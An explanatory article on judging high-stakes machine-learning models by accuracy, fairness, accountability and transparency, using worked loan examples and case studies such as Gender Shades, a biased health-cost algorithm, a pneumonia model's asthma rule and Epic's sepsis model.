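# Accuracy versus fairness, accountability and transparency as evaluation criteria for high-stakes machine learning

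## What are the four criteria, and what does each one measure?

Accuracy, fairness, accountability and transparency are four criteria for judging the machine-learning models that help institutions make decisions about people. Each model is a rule that a computer has fitted to past records to predict something about new cases. Banks use these models to screen loan applicants, employers to shortlist candidates, hospitals to allocate beds, and public agencies to choose which benefit claims to investigate for fraud. Developers usually pick a model for its accuracy, which is how well its predictions match what later happened. Fairness concerns how errors and benefits are distributed among different groups of people. Transparency concerns what people can find out about the model, and accountability concerns whether an institution has to answer for the decisions it makes using the model.

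A decision is high-stakes when it affects a person's health, liberty, livelihood, income or basic rights. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin (2018) had in mind areas such as parole, bail and medical care. A bad film recommendation does not qualify. Some cases are unclear, such as the credit limit on a store card, and some laws list high-risk uses instead of relying on a general definition.

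Fairness, accountability and transparency were first grouped under that name in a workshop, *Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency in Machine Learning* (FAT/ML), which Moritz Hardt and Solon Barocas organised at NeurIPS on December 12, 2014. Their announcement, still on the NeurIPS website, listed commerce, employment, healthcare, education and policing as areas of concern. They also raised accuracy, asking how to keep it high while removing discriminatory bias, and whether a model would stay accurate once the public could see which signals it relied on. By the time of its fifth edition, FAT/ML (2018) in Stockholm, the workshop had helped lead to a separate FAT* Conference, first held at New York University in February 2018. The conference became affiliated with the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) in 2019, according to its own history, and took its present name, ACM FAccT,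 just after the 2020 meeting.

### From records to a decision

To build a model, a lender starts with records of past borrowers. Each record contains features, such as income, existing debt and years in the current job, and a target, which is the recorded outcome the model should predict. The target might be whether the borrower defaulted within two years, which is close but not identical to what the lender cares about. A learning algorithm then searches a family of formulas for one whose outputs come close to the recorded outcomes. The formulas may be simple, such as weighted sums of the features, or complex, such as neural networks with millions of adjustable numbers.

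The result is a function that takes a new applicant's features and returns a score. Ideally the score for an applicant with features *x* is

r(x) = P(Y = 1 | X = x),

the share of people with exactly those features who have the outcome (Y = 1 means default). To get from score to action, the lender chooses a threshold *t* and flags everyone whose score is at or above it. What a flag leads to is a separate choice. The lender may refuse the loan, raise the interest rate, or pass the file to a loan officer.

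A flexible enough model can fit past records almost perfectly, including their random quirks, and still predict badly for the next applicant. Developers therefore set some records aside before training and evaluate the finished model only on this held-out test set. *Implementing Responsible AI* (Sanderson, Douglas and Lu, 2023) describes this as the usual way to measure accuracy under known, normal conditions. Medical statisticians distinguish between internal and external validation. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) defines internal validation as testing on cases from the same population as the training cases. External validation is a harder test because the cases come from another place, period or setting. In *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), the US National Institute of Standards and Technology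 says that anyone reporting accuracy should use a test set that represents the conditions of expected use and should document how the test worked.

### Accuracy

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 loan applicants, 100 will default. A model flags 120 applicants as likely to default, and 60 of them do. It misses the other 40 defaulters, wrongly flags 60 people who would have repaid, and correctly does not flag the remaining 840. Four common measures can be calculated from these counts.

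- Accuracy in the narrow sense is the share of all predictions that are correct: (60 + 840) / 1,000 = 90%.
- Precision is the share of flagged people who have the outcome: 60 / 120 = 50%.
- Recall is the share of people with the outcome whom the model flags: 60 / 100 = 60%.
- The false positive rate is the share of people without the outcome whom the model wrongly flags: 60 / 900 = 6.7%.

A rule that flags nobody also has an accuracy of 90%, because it is right about the 900 people who repay. Its recall is zero, and it is useless to the lender. The model has the same accuracy as this rule because accuracy counts a missed defaulter and a wrongly flagged customer as equally bad. Suppose a missed default costs the lender five times as much as turning away a good customer. The model's errors then cost 40 × 5 + 60 = 260 units, while flagging nobody costs 500.

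The same costs determine where the threshold belongs. If an applicant's true probability of default is *p*, flagging carries an expected cost of (1 − p) times the cost of a false positive, and not flagging carries *p* times the cost of a missed default. Flagging is the cheaper option once *p* exceeds

t = (cost of a false positive) / (cost of a false positive + cost of a missed default).

With costs of one and five, that gives one in six, or about 17%.

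Van Calster and colleagues work through a medical case of the same kind. The ADNEX model estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant, and surgeons can use it to choose between conservative and more extensive surgery. Doctors often recommend a 10% threshold for extensive surgery, which means accepting up to nine extensive operations on benign tumours for each one on a malignant tumour. Clinicians from different countries have put the reasonable threshold anywhere from 5% to 40%. At 5%, they would accept up to 19 unnecessary extensive operations for each necessary one, and at 40%, up to three for every two. Test data can't settle this disagreement because it is about how bad each kind of mistake is.

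Narrow accuracy is also what statisticians call improper. A measure is proper if no model can score better on average than one that reports the correct probabilities. Consider an applicant whose true risk of default is 30%. A lender with a 17% threshold should flag this applicant, but the flag would be wrong 70% of the time, so it lowers expected accuracy. A model that wrongly put the risk at 5% would not flag the applicant and would score higher. Van Calster and colleagues found accuracy improper at any threshold that matters in practice, other than 50% or the base rate (the share of people who have the outcome).

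Accuracy in the broad sense includes measures of the scores themselves, before anyone applies a threshold. One is the AUC ("area under the curve"), the chance that a randomly chosen person with the outcome has a higher score than a randomly chosen person without it. The loan example contains 100 × 900 = 90,000 pairs of one defaulter and one repayer. If the defaulter has the higher score in 72,000 of them, the AUC is 0.8. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. ADNEX had an AUC of 0.91 when tested on 894 women whose data had not been used to build it.

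The AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so it can stay high when the scores are badly wrong. Van Calster and colleagues point out that dividing every ADNEX probability by 100 would leave the AUC unchanged, although even a woman at extremely high risk would then fall below the threshold for extensive surgery. Checking calibration would reveal this error. A model is calibrated if, among people to whom it gives a risk of 30%, about 30% have the outcome, and likewise for every other value. But a calibrated model may still fail to separate people who have the outcome from those who don't. A model that gave each of the 1,000 loan applicants a risk of 10% would be perfectly calibrated and would have an AUC of 0.5. After comparing 32 measures, Van Calster and colleagues recommend reporting the AUC, a calibration plot, a plot of the scores for people with and without the outcome, and a measure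 of clinical utility, which weights errors by their consequences.

### Fairness between groups

Group measures of fairness repeat this arithmetic for each group and compare the results. Four of them recur throughout the literature:

- Demographic parity: each group is selected (or flagged) at the same rate.
- Equal recall: among people who have the outcome, the model flags the same share of each group.
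- Equal false positive rates: among people who do not have the outcome, the model wrongly flags the same share of each group.
- Equal precision: among flagged people, the same share of each group has the outcome.

Suppose the 1,000 loan applicants come from two groups of 500, and 40 applicants in group A and 60 in group B will default.

| | Group A | Group B | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |
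| Will default | 40 | 60 | 100 |
| Flagged | 48 | 72 | 120 |
| Flagged and will default | 24 | 36 | 60 |
| Accuracy | 92% | 88% | 90% |
| Share flagged | 9.6% | 14.4% | 12% |
| Recall | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| False positive rate | 5.2% | 8.2% | 6.7% |
| Precision | 50% | 50% | 50% |

This model has equal recall and precision for both groups, but it fails demographic parity and is over one and a half times as likely to wrongly flag a creditworthy applicant from group B as one from group A. The bank and its critics could each cite a correct figure to support their case. When base rates differ, as they do here (8% and 12%), no model can meet all four standards except in degenerate cases such as flagging nobody.

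The most important disparity to measure depends on what happens to the people a model flags. When a lender flags applicants for default risk, false positives hurt applicants who would have repaid. When a hospital flags patients for extra care, patients who need it but aren't flagged lose out, so the difference in recall between groups (the recall disparity) matters most. Demographic parity uses only the model's outputs and each person's group, but the other three measures compare predictions with recorded outcomes, so any distortion in the records affects them too.

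These measures don't cover every meaning of fairness. Sanderson and colleagues contrast group fairness with individual fairness, under which the fairest model has the lowest error rates for the largest share of individuals. This definition makes fairness nearly the same as accuracy, which removes the conflict between them. Others define individual fairness as treating similar people similarly. NIST adds that a system whose predictions are balanced across demographic groups may still be unusable for people with disabilities, a problem that comparing error rates would not reveal.

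### Transparency

People use the word "transparency" for at least three things, and a lender could offer any one of them without the others.

An interpretable model is simple enough that a person can follow how it reaches each prediction. One example is a credit scorecard that adds 20 points for a steady job and subtracts 15 for a missed payment. Rudin argues that interpretability has no all-purpose definition, since what helps a doctor may not help an engineer, but that interpretable models are usually restricted in form. They may use only a handful of features, add up separate contributions, or guarantee that the predicted risk never falls as debt rises. A black-box model is one that people can't follow, either because it is too complicated or because its owner keeps it secret. A secret model might be simple enough to follow once published, but publication would do little to make a complicated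 model easier to understand.

A post-hoc explanation uses a separate method to explain a black box's predictions afterwards, without replacing the black box. For example, a rejected applicant might read that a high debt-to-income ratio contributed most to the score. Such methods may explain a single prediction or the model's overall behaviour. *GFGE* (2026), a recent framework for classifying them, also separates methods tied to one type of model from methods that work on any. Rudin objects that all such explanations must fail to match the original model somewhere, because one that matched it everywhere would be the same model and make the black box unnecessary. If an explanation agrees with the model 90% of the time, a reader cannot tell whether their own case is in the other 10%.

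Public disclosure is information about the system as a whole rather than about any one prediction. Sanderson and colleagues include the type of algorithm, the training and test data, the training procedure, the measured performance, and the fact that people are dealing with an automated system. Developers of AI models often publish such details in a short document called a model card. *Whose Transparency is it Anyway?* (Smith, Chopra and colleagues, 2026) cites an audit of over 32,000 model cards that found the information uneven and often missing.

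Terminology varies between sources. NIST uses "transparency" for what happened in a system, "explainability" for how it reached a decision, and "interpretability" for why, in the sense of what the output means to the user. Rudin instead uses "interpretability" for a property of the model's form. Readers comparing documents need to check how each one defines the terms.

Under any of these definitions, success depends on the audience. *Interpretable to Whom?* (2018) bases its analysis on this point. A weighted sum of 12 features is clear to the statistician who built it but may be opaque to an applicant rejected on the basis of it, and a regulator may want error rates by group instead of either person's preferred explanation. Smith and colleagues found some evidence of the same divide when they surveyed 250 users of generative AI, 94 people who build it, and 56 who work on policy. Among the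 builders, 53% thought that current transparency practices reflected their needs very well, compared with 49% of the policy group and 28% of the users. The three groups largely agreed on what transparency was for, so the gap seems to come from what developers provide. The exact percentages should not carry much weight, because chatbots are not credit models and the researchers recruited partly through personal contacts. The direction is what one would expect when technical people design disclosures with other technical people in mind.

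### Accountability

The political scientist Mark Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), defined accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Later writers on algorithms have widely adopted this definition, which is narrower than everyday use, where "accountability" can mean almost any kind of good conduct. When a bank refuses a loan, the bank is the actor, and the forum might be a court, a financial regulator or an ombudsman.

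The definition requires an obligation, which excludes a bank that explains itself only when it chooses to. Bovens holds that transparency is not enough because the account must go to a specific forum, not just to the public. A bank could publish its model's code and every error rate without having accounted to anyone, if no particular body had examined the material or could act on it. Bovens chose the word "consequences" over "sanctions" because ombudsmen in many countries cannot punish anyone but still obtain redress. Consequences must be possible, but they need not follow in every case.

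Researchers disagree more about who belongs in the forum and who counts as the actor. According to *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022), suffering harm from blameworthy conduct almost always qualifies a person for the forum, though others may belong there too. *Can AI be Accountable?* (Kun, 2025) treats AI itself as the actor. It asks whether a forum can request information from the AI, discuss that information and impose sanctions, and finds that today's AI too often fails this test. Because nobody can fine or dismiss a credit model, the definition makes better sense for high-stakes decisions when the actor is an institution, either the one that uses the model or the one that built it.

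Accountability can exist in form only when one institution designs a system and another uses it. *Towards Accountability in the Use of Artificial Intelligence for Public Administrations* (2021) considers a public body that uses software whose designer had other priorities. If citizens can demand answers only from the public body, the official who replies has to explain choices that the designer made.

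### Why the four do not fit on one scale

An analyst with a table of predictions, outcomes and group labels can compute accuracy and every group measure of fairness in an afternoon, then plot one against the other. Suppose a lender has three candidate models. The first has an accuracy of 90% and a recall disparity of 20 percentage points, the second 89% and 5 points, and the third 88% and 10 points. The second is better than the third on both criteria, so the lender has no reason to choose the third on these criteria alone. The first and second form the Pareto frontier, the set of models for which no alternative is better on one criterion without being worse on another.

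*A Theoretical Approach to Characterize the Accuracy-Fairness Trade-off Pareto Frontier* (2023) proves that, under certain conditions, accuracy along the frontier drops sharply as a developer pushes fairness too far. In practice, lenders have to estimate the frontier. The formal theory began by assuming full knowledge of how features and outcomes are distributed, but lenders have only a finite sample, which is the case *The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy Frontier* (2025) analyzes. Even a lender that knew the frontier exactly would still have to decide whether one point of accuracy is worth 15 points of recall disparity. According to NIST, analysis can show that a trade-off exists and how large it is, but the choice depends on the values at stake.

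Transparency is harder to plot, but parts of it can be measured. *Disciplining Deliberation* (2024) treats interpretability as a limit on which models a developer may consider. The tradeoff is then whatever accuracy the developer loses by staying within that limit, which may be nothing. Disclosure can also be counted, and one Stanford index scores the developers of large AI models on 100 indicators of openness. Such a count records what a company has released, but not whether a rejected applicant can use it. That depends on the applicant as much as the company, and two readers of the same document may give opposite answers.

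Accountability is a property of the institution that uses a model, so it can't be measured by testing the model. Two banks could run identical copies of a credit model on similar customers, with the same accuracy and recall disparity, and still differ in accountability because one must justify refusals to an ombudsman who can reverse them and the other answers to nobody.

*Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (2017) notes that, unlike accuracy, criteria such as safety and nondiscrimination often cannot be completely quantified. An analyst can easily compute the four group measures of nondiscrimination, but the results do not show which one captures the wrong in question. A comparison that uses only numbers tends to omit accountability first. Sanderson and colleagues catalogued ten interactions between the principles of responsible AI, including those between accuracy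 and fairness and between accuracy and explainability, but left out accountability, partly because it was not easy to quantify.

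## How can a model with a high test score fail in use?

A score on held-out data estimates how well a model will predict the recorded target for new cases from the same population (Liang, 2025, *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models*). A hospital or lender that adopts a model because of its score also assumes that the average score holds for each group of people, that the target is what it cares about, and that patterns in the records will still hold if it changes how it treats people. It further assumes that its own cases resemble the test cases and that better predictions will lead to better outcomes. Each of these assumptions has failed in a system that people used or came close to using.

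### The average hides a group

Accuracy in a whole population is a weighted average of the accuracy in its groups:

accuracy = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₖaₖ,

where *w* is a group's share of the test cases and *a* is the accuracy within that group. A group that makes up 4% of the test set can lower the total by at most four percentage points, even if the model is wrong about every member.

In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) measured this effect in three commercial services from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ that labelled photographed faces as male or female. The two existing photograph collections they examined consisted mostly of lighter-skinned people (79.6% and 86.2%), so they built their own from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. A dermatologist made the final judgement of each person's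 skin type on a six-point scale, and the researchers grouped the types into lighter and darker.

Overall accuracy ranged from 87.9% to 93.7%. The error rates by group were much further apart:

| | Share of people | Microsoft | Face++ | IBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darker-skinned women | 21.3% | 20.8% | 34.5% | 34.7% |
| Darker-skinned men | 25.0% | 6.0% | 0.7% | 12.0% |
| Lighter-skinned women | 23.3% | 1.7% | 6.0% | 7.1% |
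| Lighter-skinned men | 30.3% | 0.0% | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| Everyone | 100% | 6.3% | 10.0% | 12.1% |

A breakdown by sex or skin type alone would have understated the problem. IBM's error rate was 20.3% for all women and 22.4% for all darker-skinned people, but 34.7% for darker-skinned women.

How much a high error rate for one group raises the overall error rate depends on that group's share of the test set. In IJB-A, an older US government benchmark, darker-skinned women made up 4.4% of the people and lighter-skinned men 59.4%. If IBM's four error rates had been the same on IJB-A, its overall error rate would have been about 5% instead of 12%, even though the service would have been no more accurate for any group.

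Buolamwini and Gebru checked whether poor photographs could explain the gap, since the European portraits tended to be sharper than the African ones. They looked separately at the 437 South African members, whose portraits were of good quality and who had the widest range of skin types. In this group, Microsoft's service made no mistakes on men or lighter-skinned women but misclassified 23.8% of darker-skinned women.

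Labelling a face as male or female is not in itself a high-stakes decision, but police forces use related face-recognition software to identify suspects. The researchers ran their tests in April and May 2017, so the error rates describe products of that time. Any model's overall score can hide a high error rate for one group, and that group need not be demographic.

In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) tested a model that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, on 198,494 visits to the nine hospitals of the Mass General Brigham system. The model's AUC was 0.89 overall, 0.88 for White patients and 0.92 for Black patients, so a check by race would have raised little concern. But it was only 0.75 for patients admitted from the emergency department and 0.74 for patients in the most urgent triage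 category.

The overall figure is higher because the AUC compares pairs of patients, and many of the pairs are easy. About half of them match a sepsis patient admitted from the emergency department with a patient without sepsis who went home. A doctor on a ward has the harder task of telling apart patients who are all ill enough to be in hospital.

### The target is a poor substitute

Many US health systems run care-management programmes that give patients with complex needs extra nursing and appointments. Places are expensive, so the systems use commercial models to decide who should get one. By industry estimates, such models cover about 200 million Americans a year. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied one of the most widely used models, with unusual access to its inputs, outputs and target.

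The data covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. The hospital automatically put forward patients for the programme if they scored above the 97th percentile. It referred those above the 55th to their own doctors, who considered whether the programme would help them.

The model did not use race. It predicted each patient's total medical cost over the following year, about equally well for Black and White patients. Among patients with the median score, the average cost was $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for White patients. Someone checking calibration against cost, the model's own target, would have found almost nothing wrong. But at the 97th percentile of scores, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average and White patients had 3.8. Black patients also had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes, anaemia and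 kidney failure than White patients with the same score.

Cost measures the care people receive, which can differ from the care they need. Care for Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than care for White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. All the patients had insurance, so Obermeyer and colleagues considered other explanations, including transport, the demands of work and childcare, distrust of the health system, and how doctors perceive and treat Black patients. Whatever the causes, a model that predicted cost perfectly would still have understated Black patients' needs.

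Comparing models on the usual measure would not have exposed the problem. The Society of Actuaries compared ten of the most widely used models, including this one, by how accurately they predicted cost. A health system that bought the top-scoring model would have bought the best predictor of cost, which was the wrong target.

To estimate the effect on selection, the researchers simulated a correction. They replaced the healthiest White patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients from below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised Black patients' share of those automatically put forward from 17.7% to 46.5%.

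A new target alone would not produce a change that large. Ragnedda and Ruiu (2026), in *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score*, attribute the 46.5% to replacing cost with a closer measure of need, but the figure comes from swapping patients whose illnesses the researchers already knew. When Obermeyer and colleagues trained new models on the hospital's data, Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the target was cost and 26.7%, nearly double, when it was the number of active chronic conditions. The chronic-conditions model was worse at predicting cost. Its highest-scoring 3% of patients accounted for 12.1% of all costs, compared with 16.5% for the cost model.

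Whether that drawback matters depends on the programme's purpose. The manufacturer could argue that a programme meant to save money should select expensive patients. Obermeyer and colleagues answer that such programmes mainly prevent sudden deterioration, so avoidable emergency and hospital costs would be a better target than total cost. Test data can show how the choice of target changes who is selected, but someone still has to decide what the programme should achieve. Ragnedda and Ruiu think auditors should ask who chose the objective and what alternatives they considered. Auditors who take the objective as given could approve a policy that was unequal from the start.

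### Past decisions distort the records

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a US research project from the mid-1990s that compared ways of predicting which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest as outpatients. The project rejected a neural network even though, on one set of records, its AUC of 0.86 was well above the 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler method that adds up weighted features.

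The researchers had also fitted a less accurate model made of written rules, and one rule was that asthma lowers a pneumonia patient's risk of death. In the records, pneumonia patients with a history of asthma did die less often than other patients, because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care and the treatment worked well. A hospital that used the prediction to send these patients home would have withdrawn the care that kept their death rate low.

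Testing on held-out records can't reveal this flaw, because doctors treated patients in the test and training sets the same way. Suppose 5% of asthma patients die when they receive intensive care and 20% would die if sent home. A model that predicts 5% is correct on every test set drawn from these hospitals. But a hospital deciding whether to admit a patient needs the 20% figure, which doesn't appear in its records. Correcting the model would lower its test score, because its predictions would no longer match the outcomes of asthma patients who received intensive care.

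The researchers found the flaw because they could read the rules, and they inferred that the neural network must have learned the same pattern. They knew several ways to remove the asthma effect from the network, such as retraining it without asthma patients, but they worried about similar patterns they hadn't thought of. Pregnant women with pneumonia, for example, might also receive unusually aggressive care and so appear to be at low risk. The researchers used logistic regression instead, which had the same asthma problem but let them correct it by changing a single weight.

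Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues fitted a newer type of readable model to 14,199 pneumonia patients from the same project. It again associated asthma with lower risk, and also linked chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain to lower risk. They suspected a similar explanation, that these patients got earlier or more intensive care, but had not confirmed it. In a later talk, *Friends Dont Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models* (2022), Caruana said that the uncorrected model suited health insurers. An insurer wants to know what will happen to patients under normal care, whereas a doctor choosing the care needs to know what would happen under each option.

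An earlier decision about a person can also keep their outcome out of the records, which is called the selective labels problem. *Bridging Predictions and Interventions* (Raji, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a defendant whom a judge detains before trial. Nobody can observe whether that person would have come to court if released. Lenders have the same problem because they never find out whether the applicants they refused would have repaid.

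A model can score well on a test and still fail in use if its data include only people who passed an earlier screening. Suppose 1,000 people with short job histories apply to a lender. Loan officers interview them all and approve the 100 who seem most reliable, and five of those default. Of the other 900, 20% would have defaulted, but the lender has no record of this because they never received loans. A model that uses job history but not the interviews will estimate a 5% risk for such applicants. The estimate will also match the default rate in the held-out loans, because those borrowers passed the same interviews. If the lender then stops interviewing and approves all 1,000 on the basis of that estimate, 185 will default.

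Adding more records of the same kind would not help. The lender could approve a small random sample of the people it would normally refuse, and accept some losses to learn their default rate. Courts have less freedom to experiment with people's liberty or the public's safety. Raji and colleagues add that records can become outdated. If a court has since adopted measures that help defendants appear for trial, a model built on older cases will overstate the present risk.

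### The hospital differs from the test

Epic Systems, a large US supplier of electronic health records, released a sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Fast treatment saves lives in sepsis, so the model recalculated each patient's risk every 15 minutes and alerted staff when the risk passed a threshold. According to Raji and colleagues, the model's reported AUC was over 0.80.

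An outside test produced a much lower figure. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) examined 38,455 hospital stays, 7% of which involved sepsis, and found an AUC of 0.63. According to the summary in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025), the model missed 67% of the patients with sepsis while producing alerts for 18% of all hospitalised patients. At those rates, 1,000 stays would include 70 patients with sepsis. The model would produce alerts for 180 patients, but only about 23 of them would have sepsis, so roughly seven in eight alerts would be false. Choosing 180 patients at random would catch about 13 of the 70.

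Hospitals could have lowered the threshold to catch more cases, but this would have caused more false alarms. The AUC would have stayed at 0.63, which is closer to the 0.5 expected from guessing than to the figure the developer had reported.

Part of the gap arose because Epic and the outside researchers defined sepsis differently. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* reports one researcher's view that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that it defined sepsis by billing codes, which the outside researchers thought too imprecise to matter to patients. The model also used antibiotic orders as an input. A doctor who orders antibiotics often already suspects an infection, so an alert that follows the order may be accurate but too late to be useful.

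Performance also varied between hospitals. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) reports that the AUC in outside tests of this first version ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83. A hospital that relied on any one of those results could have badly misjudged how well the model would work for its own patients.

Epic released a second version in 2022. It uses a more flexible type of model, and each health system can adjust it using its own past records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested both versions on 227,091 patient encounters at four US health systems. All four had adjusted the new version to local data before using it.

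| | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| AUC, lowest to highest of the four systems | 0.65–0.84 | 0.82–0.92 |
| Precision when recall is 60% | 7–14% | 13–26% |

The new version was better at every site, and its results were in line with the AUC of 0.83 to 0.86 from Epic's own tests. But at the threshold that caught 60% of sepsis cases, 74% to 87% of the patients the model flagged did not have sepsis. That threshold was a score of 14 at the University of Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta, so a hospital that copied another's setting could miss many cases or overwhelm its staff with alerts. The test also left out 10% to 30% of sepsis cases, depending on the site. These patients met the definition within an hour of evaluation, before a blood count was available, and Epic recommends ignoring the model's scores at that stage.

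Dutta and colleagues tested the second version against three official definitions of sepsis. The AUC was 0.85 under the definition the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention uses for surveillance, 0.89 under the one common in research, and 0.94 under the one used for hospital quality reporting. The model's scores were the same each time and only the definition of sepsis changed, so a single AUC for sepsis means little without the definition.

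They also checked whether the model was just following doctors' suspicions. Under the research definition, the AUC did not fall when they counted only predictions made before doctors ordered blood cultures or intravenous antibiotics, but it fell to 0.75 when they counted only predictions made before the first order for lactic acid, a blood test doctors use when they suspect sepsis. The new version therefore seems to add some information beyond doctors' suspicions, though less than the overall AUC suggests.

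Many hospitals have yet to benefit from the second version. As of August 2025, Epic reported that 95 organisations, with 731 hospitals in total, were using it, and that more than 100 organisations were still using the first version.

### Nothing improves

The sepsis studies measured predictions, which can't show whether fewer patients die, because a risk score can help a patient only if someone acts on it and the action works. Predictions brought little visible gain in the well-known case of Wisconsin's Dropout Early Warning System, which identifies students at risk of dropping out so schools can step in. Juan Perdomo and colleagues studied the system in 2023 using observational data, and Liu and colleagues summarise the effects on students as weak or null. Observational data can't rule out a small benefit, but these results give little reason to expect a large one.

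Liu and colleagues contrast this with a six-year randomised trial at Georgia State University, where a data-driven advising programme raised graduation rates by seven percentage points. The trial tested the predictions and the advising together, so it can't show how much the predictions contributed. It does show that Wisconsin's schools would have needed an intervention that helps the listed students, as well as the list itself.

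Staff may also ignore the predictions. In an earlier pilot that Liu and colleagues describe, researchers randomly gave some employment caseworkers access to a tool that recommended a programme for each jobseeker, and the caseworkers largely disregarded it. Raji and Liu (2025), in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*, model three reasons for such behaviour:

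- People who see scores for only a few of their cases may stick to their usual routine for all of them.
- People with limited time respond less as the number of high-risk alerts grows.
- People who see the model make mistakes come to trust it less.

These are assumptions drawn from psychology, and Raji and Liu explore them mathematically and in simulations. They fit the worry about alert fatigue in hospitals, where nurses may overlook a model's correct alarms because it raises so many false ones.

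Even when staff follow the scores and the help is effective, it may go to the wrong people. Schools usually offer help to the students most likely to drop out, who may not be the students whom the help would keep in school. Raji and colleagues express the difference using two outcomes for each person. Y(1) is what happens if the person receives the intervention and Y(0) is what happens if they don't. A rule based on risk selects a person with features *x* if

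E[Y(0) | X = x] > t,

where E means the average among people with those features. A rule based on benefit selects the person if

E[Y(1) − Y(0) | X = x] > t.

The second formula applies when a higher Y is better, such as when Y means graduating. If Y means dropping out, the benefit is the reduction, Y(0) − Y(1). The threshold *t* can differ between the two rules.

Suppose a school can offer mentoring to 100 students and has two groups of 100 to choose from:

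| | Dropout risk without mentoring | Dropout risk with mentoring | Dropouts prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 80% | 78% | 2 |
| Group B | 40% | 20% | 20 |

Selecting by risk picks group A and prevents two dropouts, while selecting by benefit picks group B and prevents 20. The risk model in this example is already perfect, so improving its accuracy could not prevent more dropouts.

Sometimes predicting the outcome is enough. In Raji and colleagues' example of deciding whether to carry an umbrella, everyone knows what an umbrella does, so the only thing to predict is rain. Predicting risk is also enough if the people at highest risk gain the most, as the health systems in the Obermeyer study assumed about their sickest patients. The effects of mentoring and housing support are less predictable and may vary from person to person.

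There are still good arguments for ranking people by risk. It puts the worst-off first, which many people think is right even if the same money would do more good elsewhere. Risk is also easier to estimate than benefit. Benefit is the difference between a person's outcome with the intervention, Y(1), and without it, Y(0). Nobody observes both for the same person, so estimating the difference takes an experiment or strong assumptions. US homelessness services widely adopted the VI-SPDAT, a questionnaire that ranks people by their risk of returning to homelessness without extra housing support. According to Raji and colleagues, the services did so after a federal requirement to set priorities in some formal way. Raji and colleagues object to organisations letting their choice of tool decide whether to help those in most danger or those who would gain most, when they could discuss that question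 openly.

If the students at highest risk gain little from mentoring, the school could also look for something that would help them more. Raji and colleagues cite recent work in which expanding access to a service did more for social welfare than improving predictions about who should receive it. A school district choosing between a better model and more mentors would have to compare the two, but a test score evaluates only the model.

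### Which failures would a better test catch?

Some of these failures come from testing too little, and others would survive any test that only compares predictions with recorded outcomes.

| Failure | What would reveal it | What remains to be decided |
|---|---|---|
| The average hides a group | Error rates for each group and combination of groups | How large a gap is acceptable |
| The hospital differs from the test | A trial run on local patients, with a clinically meaningful outcome | How many false alarms to accept |
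| The target is a poor substitute | A comparison of scores with other measures of the goal | What the programme is for |
| Past treatment changed the outcomes | Expert review of the model's patterns, or an experiment | Which patterns to remove |
| Past decisions hid the outcomes | Outcomes for people who would normally be refused or detained | Whether collecting them is justified |
| Nothing improves | A comparison of people's outcomes with and without the model | Whom to help first |

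Better ordinary testing deals well with the first two problems. Buolamwini and Gebru needed only a more balanced set of photographs and results broken down by group. Epic's first version would have looked weak to any hospital that ran it on its own patients before turning on the alerts, as Mass General Brigham did with the second version. These tests require no new theory, but a hospital needs staff to run them and reliable data on each patient's group.

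The cost model and the pneumonia network are harder cases because both predicted their targets well. Testers could compare the cost model's scores with patients' illnesses only after someone doubted that cost was the right target. In the pneumonia project, the warning came from people who knew enough medicine to find a rule absurd. Transparency helps here in a way that accuracy can't, because it lets people with relevant knowledge see what the model has learned and object to it. For Wisconsin's warnings, the missing criterion is benefit to the students, and measuring it requires studying what schools do with the scores.

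Defenders of these models can reply that the alternative is usually human judgement, which also fails, and evidence from the Obermeyer study partly supports them. Doctors in that study had the final say over who joined the care programme, and they could see patient information beyond the score. The patients who enrolled were 19.2% Black, which was not statistically distinguishable from the 18.3% expected from random selection among patients with similar scores. Selection by predicted number of chronic conditions would have raised the share to 29.2%, and those patients would have accounted for 7.6% of all active chronic conditions in the population, compared with 3.3% for the patients who enrolled. Staffing and eligibility rules also affected enrolment, so doctors aren't solely responsible for the gap. Still, doctors corrected only a small part of the model's bias, and a model with a better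 target would have corrected much more. The bias itself began with people, since the cost records reflected years of unequal care.

The evidence on sepsis is more mixed. When the second version of Epic's model correctly flagged a patient, it did so a median of 1.4 to 7.1 hours before doctors first ordered antibiotics, cultures or a lactate test, depending on the health system. This extra time is valuable if staff act on the alert. But the medians exclude the 40% of cases that the model missed at the threshold used, some of which doctors may have recognised without it.

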